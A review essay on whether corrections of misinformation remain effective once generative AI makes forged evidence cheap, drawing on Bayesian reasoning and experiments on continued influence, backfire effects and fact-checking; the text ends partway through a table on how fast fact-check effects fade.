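# Do Corrections Still Work When Fabricated Evidence Is Free to Produce?

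## What corrections are, and why the price of forgery matters

A correction tells people that something they have heard, or may soon hear, is false or rests on bad evidence. Newspapers, health agencies and fact-checking organisations all issue corrections, and psychologists have studied for decades how well they work. In most of the experiments, participants read a claim without any fabricated evidence, such as a forged bank record or a fake recording, and later read that the claim was wrong. Outside the laboratory, convincing forgeries used to take skill, time and money, but generative AI has made them much easier and cheaper to produce. Some, but perhaps not all, of what psychologists learned about corrections may depend on forgery being difficult and expensive.

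Suppose a message in a neighbourhood chat group falsely claims that the corner bakery sells mouldy bread. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* calls such false information "misinformation" whether people spread it by mistake or on purpose, and keeps "disinformation" for the deliberate kind. Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *False and Misleading Information*, an evidence review for the British government, reserve "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. The handbook's wider definition is more useful for studying corrections, because a neighbour who believes the story is equally mistaken whether it came from a rival baker who invented it or a worried parent who forwarded it.

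The next day a food inspector writes to the group that she has visited the bakery and found the bread fresh. This is *debunking*, correcting a false claim after people have seen it. *Prebunking* prepares people beforehand. A week earlier, for example, the group's moderator might have warned members that stories about local shops often use pictures taken from elsewhere. If the moderator had also shown a weak example of such a story and refuted it, psychologists would call the warning an *inoculation*. Suppose a neighbour believes the inspector's message but keeps buying her bread at the supermarket because the bakery seems a bit dirty. This is the *continued-influence effect*, in which information keeps shaping people's reasoning after a credible correction.

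Experimenters measure a correction's effect by comparing corrected readers with another group. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) describes two usual choices. One group reads the misinformation but no correction, and the difference between this group and the corrected readers is the correction's effect. The other group never reads the misinformation. If corrected readers still rely on the false story more than this group does, the correction has not fully removed its influence. Laboratory experiments usually find that some influence remains, even among people who remember the correction. Whether these people are wrong to keep relying on the false story depends partly on what the correction told them.

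### Denying the claim and discrediting the evidence

Suppose a video shows a politician pocketing an envelope of cash. "He did not take the bribe" is a *rebutting correction*, a statement that the claim itself is false. "The video of him is fake" is an *undercutting correction*, a statement that the evidence is worthless, which leaves open whether he took a bribe.

The distinction comes from philosophy. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) illustrates it with an object that looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. If you then learn that red lamps are shining on it, you lose that reason but gain no reason to think the object is some other colour. You can no longer assume that it would look red only if it were red. Similarly, a forged document would look the same whether or not the claim were true.

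### How far a document should move belief

The standard tool for weighing evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the basic rule for revising probabilities, then takes one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain politician took a bribe, and then a document turns up that appears to be a bank record of the payment. Where forgery is costly, such a document might turn up with probability 0.5 if he took the bribe and 0.01 if he did not, a likelihood ratio of 50. Out of 1,000 politicians under this kind of suspicion, 100 took a bribe, and documents turn up against 50 of them. Documents also turn up against 9 of the 900 innocent ones. So 50 of the 59 politicians with a document against them are guilty, and belief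 that this politician took the bribe should rise from 10% to about 85%.

Now let forgery be free, so that a document turns up against an innocent politician with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.25. Documents turn up against 360 innocent politicians as well as the 50 guilty ones, and belief should rise only to about 12%. The document may look exactly the same as before. What has changed is how easily it could exist if the claim were false. (Leaving the 0.5 alone is a simplification, since people would forge evidence against the guilty too. Raising it to 0.7 brings the answer to 16%, which is still a long way from 85%.)

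If an expert then shows that the document is a forgery, belief should go back to about 10%, not to zero. Suppose forgers target one politician in a hundred regardless of guilt. Of every 1,000 politicians, they hit 1 who is guilty and 9 who are innocent, so one target in ten is guilty, the same proportion as before any document appeared. Baker-Hytch and Benton's *Defeatism Defeated* gives the general formula as Pr(p | q & d) ≈ Pr(p), where p is the claim, q the evidence and d the discovery that undercuts it.

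The sign means "roughly equal" because the discovery can itself be informative. If half of the guilty leave a real record, and their enemies forge one only when there is none, then forgeries are half as common against the guilty as against the innocent, and the figure drops to about 5%. If the typical forger knows of a real bribe but cannot prove it, the figure rises above 10%.

Baker-Hytch and Benton set out the formula to criticise it as an account of how people lose knowledge, and one of their objections helps explain why the price of forgery matters. They point out that an appearance never favours a claim over the rival story that the claim is false and the appearance misleading. In the bank example, the record is certain to exist if he took no bribe and somebody forged a record, but has only a 50% chance of existing if he took the bribe. When the forgery story is still the less likely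 of the two, that is because it was so improbable to begin with, largely because forgery was expensive.

A rebutting correction works differently with the same numbers. Suppose an auditor announces that there was no bribe. This auditor would clear 90% of innocent politicians and, through error or favour, 10% of guilty ones.

| What people have learned | Belief if forgery is costly | Belief if forgery is free |
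|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| A document has turned up | 85% | 12% |
| The document is a forgery | about 10% | about 10% |
| The auditor denies the bribe; nobody has challenged the document | 38% | 1.5% |

These figures can be used to judge whether leftover belief is a mistake. Someone who still thinks the bribe 40% likely after learning that the document is a forgery has not fully discarded it, but the same belief is reasonable if forgery is expensive and they have heard only the auditor. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen, 2020) argues similarly that the continued-influence effect can be reasonable, depending on how reliable people think the two sources are. Many of the study's 101 participants accepted the assumptions that make it reasonable, although very few managed the full calculation.

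In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) compared people's belief in a bribery story after a correction with their starting belief. Their 200 American participants read that one prosecutor accused a politician of taking a bribe and, later, that a second prosecutor denied it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the bribe rose by about eight points after the accusation. After the denial, it was statistically indistinguishable from its starting level, whether or not the politician belonged to the participant's own party. This suggests that corrections can work, but with a rise of only eight points, any lingering effect would be hard to detect. The accusation also came without evidence, and one backed by a convincing document might have moved people much further.

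### How cheap forgery has become

The jump from 0.01 to 0.4 is an assumption for this example. The real change depends on what somebody wants to forge.

Faking an everyday photograph, such as one of mouldy bread from the corner bakery, costs almost nothing. Doyle (2025), in *No Skills Needed*, reported that OpenAI made ChatGPT's new image generator free to all users less than a week after its launch, and that users were soon describing convincing fake receipts and passports. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as spoiled food, dented cars and receipts. They then used six image generators to make fake counterparts. Their 136 lay participants told real from fake 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% of the time for the two strongest generators, no better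 than chance.

Financial records may be nearly as easy to forge. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents change the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine statements, pay stubs and tax forms while leaving the layout and amounts alone. Three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know about the edits, gave 132 judgements on the files. Only 14 (10.6%) pointed to a real sign of forgery. The percentage deserves little weight because this is a tiny study from a fraud-detection firm, with no untouched files for comparison. How the reviewers spotted those signs is more informative, and is discussed below.

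Identity documents are harder to forge because their fixed typefaces and strictly placed fields leave little room for error. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on these documents, concludes that AI tools do not yet produce forgeries that are flawless throughout. Vinogradov (2025), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, suggests that people may overestimate the risk of AI forgeries that would survive forensic examination. But few people who see a passport on social media will examine it forensically. The World Economic Forum (2025) reported that AI-assisted forgeries made up 2% of fake documents identified in 2025, up from none the year before, though this count excludes forgeries that nobody caught.

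### Where the price could matter

Cheap forgery could give false claims more support than they used to have. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) noted that people trust recordings partly because faking them has been slow and expensive. A reader who keeps that habit after forgery becomes cheap will believe the bribery story at 85% when the document warrants 12%. A reader who adjusts fully is protected from forgeries, but a genuine bank record will also shift this reader's belief by only two points. Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) treats this loss of information as the main harm of deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares (2022) argues that the harm might be negligible even if such fakes fool people more often. Experiments are needed to find out how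 ordinary readers adjust.

Corrections could also lose authority, since they need evidence too. Suppose the politician answers the accusation by publishing a bank statement with no suspicious payment in it. If an innocent man could produce such a statement with probability 0.9, and a guilty one with an AI editing tool could produce it with probability 0.8, the statement should lower belief in his guilt from 12% to 11%. A reader who trusts the accusing document as much as before forgery became easy, but discounts the bank statement because it could be forged, ends at 83%, and more documents from the politician won't lower that much.

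AI-made forgeries may also add to the work of checking. According to Baird and colleagues, AI-made content reached a 16% share in 2025–26 in the fact-checking briefs that the European Digital Media Observatory compiles, which did not track it as a category before March 2023. Each item may also take longer to check. In the loan study, all 14 well-founded suspicions came from numbers that failed to match, within a file or between files, rather than from the look of a page. The reviewers raised no well-founded suspicions about the 31 files that contained no mismatch. A more careful forger would have left no mismatches, and the reviewers would have had to ask the bank.

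Automatic screening did not close the gap in the study by Tan and colleagues. The four AI models tested, now a generation or more old, never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from one of the two strongest generators. For images like those, the models would report "no sign of forgery" for all of the real photographs and about 94% of the fakes. That result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favor of authenticity, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether an image is real.

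### What "free" leaves out

Making a forgery is only part of deceiving people with it. The University of Technology Sydney's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) explains expense fraud with the "fraud triangle", which holds that a cheat needs an incentive, a way to excuse the act, and an opportunity. AI tools increase the opportunity but do not, on their own, give more people a reason to deceive.

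The forger also needs an audience. The experts whom Baird and colleagues consulted stressed that false content becomes a problem for society when it is amplified on a large scale, not simply by existing. A fake bank record that eleven people see does the politician very little harm, and reaching a million may still take money, luck or a network of accounts. Credible sources are also scarce. People judge a document partly by who vouches for it, and an image generator cannot supply the reputation of a newspaper or a prosecutor's office.

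Finally, the risk of getting caught discourages forgery even when the software is free. Tan and colleagues mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and imposed sanctions for submitting it. Sanctions can deter a litigant who has to sign the filing, but they are almost no threat to someone posting anonymously. So the 0.4 in the bribery example fits a document that appears online with no known source, but the right number may still be close to 0.01 for one that a bank officer produces under oath.

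## The warehouse fire experiments: why a retracted claim keeps its influence

Much of what psychologists know about the continued-influence effect comes from experiments with short, invented news stories, the best known of which is about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used it in 1988 in one of the first studies of the effect, Johnson and Seifert adapted it in 1994, and other researchers have reused it many times since. In every version, somebody reports a likely cause of the fire that later turns out to be wrong. The experimenters then check whether readers' answers about the fire still reflect that cause.

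### The closet with the gas cylinders

In Johnson and Seifert's version, readers see 15 short messages one at a time and cannot go back. The first five announce the fire and give background. In message 6, a police investigator called Lucas reports that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, which suggests careless storage. In message 13, Lucas reports that the closet was empty before the fire. This is a rebutting correction, and it doesn't explain how the mistake arose.

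Readers then answer questions from memory. Some are about facts, such as what business the firm was in. Others require an inference, such as why the fire spread so quickly or what could have caused the explosions. The experimenters count the inference answers that blame the paint or the gas. When Connor Desai and Reimers repeated the study online in 2018, "Gas cylinders were stored inside the closet" scored a point, but a vague remark about flammable things in the shop did not. The last questions check whether readers remember the correction.

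The experiments usually compare corrected readers with uncorrected readers and with people who never read the claim. Many also include a group that gets both the correction and another cause for the fire. In Johnson and Seifert's version, these readers learn in message 14 that the fire was arson. Readers given only the correction usually blame the paint and gas more often than people who never read about them. They do so less often than uncorrected readers, or sometimes just as often.

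Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) summarise the early results in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*. About 30% of Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's participants kept relying on the retracted claim, and 97% of those people could recall the correction. In Johnson and Seifert's study, over 90% of participants referred to the paint or gas at least once. This figure is hard to compare with the 30%, because it includes anyone who made even one such reference across several questions.

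The effect of a plain correction is also less stable than these numbers suggest. Connor Desai and Reimers found that it significantly reduced mentions of the paint and gas in only two of their four 2018 experiments, which had 476 participants in total. They concluded that when people answer in their own words, the benefit of a correction in this story is small and easy to miss with the sample sizes researchers have traditionally used.

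Leftover mentions of a retracted claim may look more like errors than they are, partly because they are compared with a group that never reads the claim. Hardly anyone in that group would think of gas cylinders in a stationery warehouse, so its count is close to zero, even though its members may not consider cylinders impossible. A corrected reader who thinks cylinders are no likelier than before the story began may still mention them because the story brought them to mind.

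The other feature is the explosions, which gas cylinders would explain better than envelopes and bales of paper. The explosions remain in the story after the retraction, so a reader who infers something like gas from them is using evidence that Lucas never withdrew. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, rewrote the surrounding details so that they no longer favoured the retracted cause. Readers then mentioned that cause less often than the researchers had expected. This is only suggestive, because the new version also differed in other ways, including its format as a series of tweets.

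### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that readers fail to update their picture of the event. As people read, they build a *situation model*, a mental representation of what happened and why. The gas cylinders connect the closet to the explosions, so removing them leaves a gap in the model, and people may prefer keeping a false detail to having an incomplete model.

If this updating account is right, a retracted claim should keep more influence when it explains something. Johnson and Seifert tested that prediction in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* by comparing information that gave a story its causal structure with information that the story only mentioned. According to Kan and colleagues, Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found a weaker effect for peripheral details than for central ones.

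According to the retrieval account, the failure happens later, when readers answer questions. Both the claim and the correction are in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort. Many of Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's readers remembered the correction when asked about it, but this does not refute the account, because a direct question about the correction is a stronger reminder of it than a question about fumes.

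In 2018, Connor Desai and Reimers tried to separate the two accounts by testing readers who never saw message 6. These readers first heard of the paint and gas when Lucas wrote that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty. They had no chance to build a model around the false claim, so if the updating account were right, they should hardly have used it. But they mentioned it about as often as readers who saw the claim first and the correction later. This result favours the idea that people search their memory for possible causes and come up with one that has lost its "not true" label. One of the two experiments is weak evidence, though, because even readers who saw no correction mentioned the claim about as often.

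On both accounts, the leftover influence is a fault of memory. The third explanation is that some readers reasonably distrust the correction. Lucas has contradicted himself, and nobody has said why his second message deserves more trust than his first. Suppose a reader thinks it 5% likely that a closet like this one holds gas cylinders, and considers Lucas's first message 20 times as likely if the cylinders are there as if they aren't. The message raises the probability of cylinders to 51%, and an equally strong retraction returns it to 5%. But if the reader suspects that the warehouse's owner pressured the police, the reader may consider the retraction only four times as likely if the closet was empty as if it held cylinders. The probability then falls only to 21%.

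The distrust account makes the famous 97% less damning, because people can remember a correction without believing it. It also fits the evidence that people discount a false claim more when they suspect the motives of whoever made it, and a correction more when they doubt its source. But Kan and colleagues point to many studies in which the effect persisted among people who remembered, understood and believed the correction, which distrust cannot explain.

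### A test with dead fish

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports the most direct test of the updating account so far. Hey and colleagues measured participants' situation models during the task, whereas earlier researchers had inferred them from the final answers.

Their 435 participants, all native English speakers aged 18 to 32, read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One named man said a pharmaceutical company had illegally dumped toxic waste. Later, another said there was no evidence of this and the company was not to blame. Each man was either a journalist who had reported accurately in the past or a blogger who had spread something false or misleading. Half of the participants learned this just before reading the man's statement. The other half learned it only after they had read the statement and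 answered questions about how they understood the situation.

All participants answered those nine questions after the accusation and again after the retraction. The questions covered topics such as the health risk from the water and the possible legal consequences. Participants then spent 45 minutes on filler tasks, including arithmetic and passages from *The Great Gatsby*. Finally, they rated their agreement with six statements that fitted the accusation, such as that the company should take responsibility.

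Among people who knew the sources in time, a credible accuser raised final agreement with the accusation and a credible retractor lowered it by about as much (standardised effects of 0.35 and −0.32, where 0 means no effect). Both effects were close to zero among people who learned about the sources late (0.03 and −0.05). In both groups, the more strongly the accusation remained part of someone's understanding after the retraction, the more they agreed with it at the end.

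The updating account fits this pattern well. If retrieval alone explained the pattern, people who learned late should also have used what they knew, because they had learned it long before the final questions. Hey and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have failed to recall who the sources were, but think this unlikely.

The result is mixed evidence on whether readers are rational. They gave more weight to a reliable journalist than to an unreliable blogger, as a sensible reader would. But a sensible reader who learned late that the accuser was unreliable would also lower their belief, and these readers did not. They seem to have weighed the sources while forming their picture of events and not revised it afterward. So the distrust account can explain why some corrections work better than others, but it does not show that people keep track of their evidence and revise everything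 that depended on it.

Every participant read both the accusation and the retraction, so the experiment shows what strengthened or weakened final agreement, but not how much influence the accusation kept compared with never hearing it. The questions about understanding also measure nearly the same thing as the final statements, so it is unsurprising that the two correlate. The updating account does not explain one result. Among people who knew the sources in time, understanding before the retraction predicted final answers about as well as understanding after it. The new understanding apparently did not replace the old one, and readers may have used both when answering.

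### What weakens the effect, and by how much

The most dependable remedy is to give people another explanation. Kan and colleagues tested this with 248 students who read about a minibus accident, including an early message that described the passengers as elderly. The researchers scored six answers for references to old age. Students who read no correction made 2.7 references on average, and students who had never read that the passengers were elderly made none. A correction that named the error reduced the average to 0.81, and adding that the passengers were schoolchildren reduced it to 0.20.

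A vague correction, which said only that the police had corrected the first report about the passengers, had almost no effect. When asked directly, 95.6% of the students who read it chose "elderly", compared with 96.7% of those who read no correction. The problem seems to be the correction more than the students' stubbornness, since it didn't tell them what about the passengers was wrong.

In a second story, about a burglary, a correction that both named the error and supplied an alternative eliminated the effect. Readers mentioned the supposedly stolen minivan no more often than people who had never read that it was stolen.

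Researchers usually take the success of alternatives as support for the updating account, because an alternative fills the gap in the model. But an alternative would also help a careful reasoner, because it is extra evidence against the retracted claim. Once arson explains the fire, the fire is no longer much of a reason to believe in the gas cylinders, and if the minibus was carrying schoolchildren, it probably wasn't carrying pensioners.

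A correction can also discredit whoever made the claim. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 people five invented articles. In one, a researcher recommended a blood-pressure drug for menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist said that the claim was false, revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, or did both. Revealing the funding is close to an undercutting correction because it undermines the evidence rather than disputing the claim, but every version also included advice to disregard the claim.

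On a scale from 0 to 10, reliance on the false claims averaged 6.87 without any correction and 4.11 among people who had not read the claims. It was 5.17 after the attack on the source, 4.62 after the plain correction and 4.17 after both. In a second experiment with 564 people, Ecker and colleagues also tested telling people that the source had a record of false claims, which worked better when the source was an individual than when it was a media outlet.

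The table below puts both research teams' results on one scale. Each percentage is the drop a correction produced, divided by the gap between people who read the uncorrected claim and people who never read it.

| Correction | Study | Share of the claim's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says the claim is false | Kan and colleagues, minibus story | 70% |
| Says the claim is false and gives the true facts | Kan and colleagues, minibus story | 93% |
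| Says the claim is false | Ecker and colleagues, first experiment | 82% |
| Reveals the source's conflict of interest | Ecker and colleagues, first experiment | 62% |
| Does both | Ecker and colleagues, first experiment | 98% |
| Reveals a person's record of false claims | Ecker and colleagues, second experiment | 70% |
| Reveals a media outlet's record of false claims | Ecker and colleagues, second experiment | 58% |

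Readers who reasoned well could still have produced the 62%. Discovering that a company paid a researcher makes the researcher's word weaker evidence, but rarely worthless, so some belief can reasonably remain. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because readers who fully trusted the gynaecologist had lost their reason to believe the claim and gained a reason to reject it. They should have believed it less than people who had never heard it, just as an auditor's denial would push belief in a bribe below its starting point once the bank record had proved to be a forgery. Instead, they believed it about as much. Ecker and colleagues suspect that their rating scales may hide some of the effect, because people tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

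Explaining how a false claim arose should help on any of the three accounts, because it makes the correction more memorable and tells readers why the first report existed. In their 2022 study, Connor Desai and Reimers gave 365 people the warehouse story with no correction, a plain correction, or a correction that also explained the false report as an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. People who read no correction blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as those who read any of the corrections, and neither explanation worked detectably better than the plain correction.

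One possible reason is that such an explanation has two effects that cancel out. Learning that someone in the story lied discredits the first report, but it also reminds readers that the person issuing the correction might be lying too. Connor Desai and Reimers also suggest that a physical explanation might work better than a social one. An earlier study by Bush and colleagues had tried physical explanations, for example that an expected delivery of paint and gas cylinders never arrived, and found only a marginal advantage over plain corrections.

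A warning before the story is another partial remedy. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who first received a detailed description of the continued-influence effect still showed it, though less strongly.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that alternative explanations make corrections more effective (Chan and colleagues, 2017; Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020). Kan and colleagues calculated from the average effects in the 2017 analysis that 15 participants per group would be enough to detect the effects they were looking for. In a simple comparison of two groups, a sample of that size can detect a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. Walter and Tukachinsky also concluded that corrections seldom remove a claim's influence entirely, and that more of it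 tends to remain when the correction comes late.

How well a correction works depends heavily on the story, which averages like these don't show. In a second experiment with 158 people, Connor Desai and Reimers compared the warehouse fire with a new story about a van crash, in which the false report was that the driver had been drinking. They matched the two stories for structure and length. Uncorrected readers blamed the retracted cause 2.8 times as often as readers of a plain correction in the fire story, and 19 times as often in the van story. The second figure is very uncertain because each group had only about 20 people. It could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42, but even 8 is far above the result for the fire. Connor Desai and Reimers could not explain the difference. If the field had adopted the van crash as its standard task, researchers might have come to think of corrections as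 powerful.

### When people give up the claim but keep the conclusion

Experiments of this kind mostly concern what caused an event. Outside the laboratory, false claims are often about people, and readers draw conclusions that go beyond the claim. Someone who reads that a politician took a bribe may decide that he is greedy and would probably cheat in other ways too.

van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, tested what happens to such conclusions. In their first study, 263 American adults read a news article about an invented case of fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced beliefs about the accused person's character and likely behaviour. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults, gave the same result with several forms of correction.

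The proposed explanation is that a correction addresses the evidence but seldom mentions what people inferred from it. "He did not commit fraud" contradicts the claim of fraud, but he could still be dishonest. The leftover belief is therefore understandable, though not always justified. A reader whose only reason for thinking the man dishonest was the fraud has lost that reason and should return to whatever they thought before. The same rule applies to the forged bank record, but here the reader has to apply it to their own inference, without a reminder.

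The work is part of van Huijstee's doctoral dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, which concludes that research on the accuracy of people's beliefs has probably overestimated how well corrections work. In other experiments in the dissertation, corrections changed what people believed to be true more than they changed negative attitudes. With COVID-19 misinformation, negative claims kept influencing people after a correction, while corrected positive claims backfired, leaving opinions lower than before people read them.

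Several experiments have found that a false accusation has no lasting effect on impressions of the accused once it is retracted. Ecker and Rodricks had participants read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, then retracted the statement, and impressions of the student recovered fully. *Did he or didn't he* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, and one group saw an ugly claim, later withdrawn, that he had slept with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog hard in the head, or cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree.

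All three statements made John less likeable when nobody retracted them. After the retraction, only the dog story still had a statistically detectable effect. About a fifth of the damage to John's likeability remained for both the affair and the dog, but the dog story had done twice as much damage to begin with, so a fifth of it was easier to detect. None of the damage from the tree story remained. Pooling the three experiments gave an estimated lasting effect on likeability of −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.09), which is consistent with either no effect or a modest one.

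A false accusation may outlast its correction when it fits what people already believe. Mickelberg and colleagues describe a study in which a politician was falsely accused of taking money from a convicted felon. After the correction, the accusation continued to influence only supporters of the opposing party. In another study, a false diagnosis of mental illness continued to affect people's judgements of a patient. Both claims matched what many participants already believed about politicians or patients of that kind. Participants had no prior beliefs about John. The retractions about him were also harder to miss than most real corrections, because participants read the updates one at a time and each retraction had the words "RETRACTION" and "NOT" in capital letters.

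### What the task leaves out

The false claim in these experiments is a bare assertion, so a correction has to overcome only one person's word. Readers of the warehouse story have only Lucas's word that the closet held gas cylinders, and later only his word that it did not. The blogger in the fish story shows no laboratory report, and John's acquaintances have no video of the dog.

The experimenters also wrote the story so that nobody contests the retraction, which is the last statement about the cylinders. Suppose instead that an hour after message 13 somebody posts a photograph of a closet full of gas cylinders, date-stamped the day before the fire. A reader whose belief had returned to 5%, and who thinks such a photograph is 50 times more probable if the cylinders were there, should now believe in them at 72%. If such photographs are free to fake, and one is only 1.25 times more probable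 if the cylinders were there, belief should rise only to 6%. The warehouse experiments don't show which of these two responses is closer to how real people would react.

The remedies also depend on conditions that the experimenters supplied. An honest investigator can offer an alternative explanation only after finding out what happened, and the story reveals the arson by message 14. A forger can attach documents to a false explanation before the true one is known. Discrediting a source requires that it have a name, a funder or a history. A document from an anonymous account has none of these, and anonymity may not make readers doubt it. In Hey and colleagues' experiment, people who knew only the accuser's name believed the accusation as readily as people who knew that it came from a reputable journalist.

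## Fact-checks of real claims: how much belief falls and how long it stays down

Participants in the warehouse experiment have no prior opinion about the fire. Fact-checkers, the journalists who investigate public claims and publish verdicts on them, mostly deal with claims that many people have already heard and that some would like to be true. In the 2010s, researchers worried that correcting such claims might strengthen people's belief in them.

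### The backfire effect

The best-known evidence for this worry came from an experiment about the Iraq war. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) asked 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock news article about a speech by President George W. Bush that could suggest Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. For some students, the article then described the Duelfer Report, an official investigation that found no stockpiles of such weapons and no active programme to make them.

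Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among everyone else, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' response a *backfire effect*. They suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact think of so many reasons for their original view that they become more certain of it.

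The percentages come from very few people. If about four conservatives had answered differently, the gap would have vanished, although the main statistical test used all 130 students and a five-point scale. The wording may also have mattered. Students rated the statement that Iraq had the weapons but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived. A reader might give a 40% chance that the weapons were there to be found, 20% that Saddam hid or destroyed them, and 40% that they never existed. If this reader accepts only that nobody found any weapons, that rules out the first possibility. Belief that Saddam hid or destroyed them then rises from 20% to 33%, even though belief that Iraq had any weapons falls from 60% to 33%. This can explain only part of the result, since many students probably already knew that the searches had found nothing.

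Nyhan and Reifler tried again in spring 2006 with 197 students and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. Whether the article was attributed to the New York Times or Fox News made no detectable difference. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues count backfire in two of the 2010 paper's five experiments.

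In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. None backfired. If one issue in ten produced the effect, about five of the 52 should have shown it. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Poynter (2016) described an early version of the work that covered 36 topics, in which the only backfire was again about Iraqi weapons and depended on the wording.

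A second version of the worry was that denying a myth repeats it, which makes it feel familiar and therefore true. The most cited evidence was a study of vaccine information that its authors never published. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to replicate a later experiment that had found a similar effect. The researchers found no backfire even when they added a format that listed only the myths, which should have made it especially likely. They also note that apparent backfire is more common when researchers measure a belief with a single question, because single answers are unreliable. Some corrections may still backfire with some people, but the evidence gives fact-checkers little reason to stay silent.

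### How far belief falls

The largest American trial took place during the 2020 presidential election. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments with 17,629 participants in total. They paired 21 false items then circulating, including Facebook posts, videos and fake news articles, with the matching verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. For each topic, participants saw nothing, the false item alone, or the false item followed by the fact-check. They then rated the claim on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

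The false items raised belief by 4.3 points on average, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. Fact-checks significantly reduced belief in 20 of 24 tests and backfired in none. People who read a fact-check therefore believed the claim about six points less than people who had seen nothing. In the warehouse experiments, corrected readers usually still believe the claim more than people who never saw it. Hardly anyone suspects gas cylinders in a stationery warehouse until the story mentions them, but many people already half believed the election claims, so a fact-check could also reduce belief that the experimenters had not created.

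Party loyalty mattered less than the backfire theory predicts. Both Republicans and Democrats moved towards the facts, and Democrats moved further than Republicans when the false claim suited their own side. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have seen their side's false claims more often before the experiment, or trusted PolitiFact less. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues also found that even supporters of Donald Trump changed their views about election fraud after reading fact-checks.

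Fact-checks also reduce false beliefs outside the United States. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports reductions in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, with little variation between them. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, Carey, Guess and colleagues found smaller but consistent effects, between 0.09 and 0.24 standard deviations, in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. In the American and British samples, the effect was often larger among people who approved of their national leader or distrusted the media, perhaps because these people held more false beliefs to begin with.

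### Why attitudes barely move

Correcting a politician's claims changes what people believe about those claims much more than it changes their opinion of the politician. Nyhan and colleagues tested this during the 2016 campaign, using Trump's claims about rising crime in his convention speech and about jobs in a televised debate. Fact-checks made even his supporters' beliefs about crime and unemployment more accurate but had no measurable effect on how favourably anyone viewed him. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022) describe the same pattern for COVID-19 vaccines, where corrections improved people's knowledge without making them more willing to get vaccinated.

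In the 2020 trial, participants also rated their feelings towards the people and groups in the false items on a 100-point scale. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, which fixes a coding error in the original analysis, puts the damage from a false item at 0.74 points and the gain from a fact-check at 0.80. The fact-checks seem to have undone about all of the damage, which was very small. One more story about a famous politician, true or false, changes few opinions. A false accusation against a stranger may do more damage, as it did in the invented fraud case of van Huijstee and colleagues, where a correction repaired beliefs about the fraud better than beliefs about the accused person's character.

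Unchanged support for a candidate is also weak evidence that voters ignore facts. Someone who backs Trump because of taxes or judges can accept the crime statistics and still have the same reasons to vote for him.

### How quickly the gain fades

Researchers who contact participants again usually find that much of the improvement has gone. Coppock and colleagues originally reported that 66% of the effect remained after a week and 50% after more than two weeks, but the errata lower these figures to 49% and 34%, and the second is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only one of the six fact-checks that the researchers followed for more than two weeks still had a detectable effect. The ten-country trial in the table below, *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, took place in June and July 2021.

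| Trial | Time since the fact-check | What was left of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues, corrected figures | One week | 49% |
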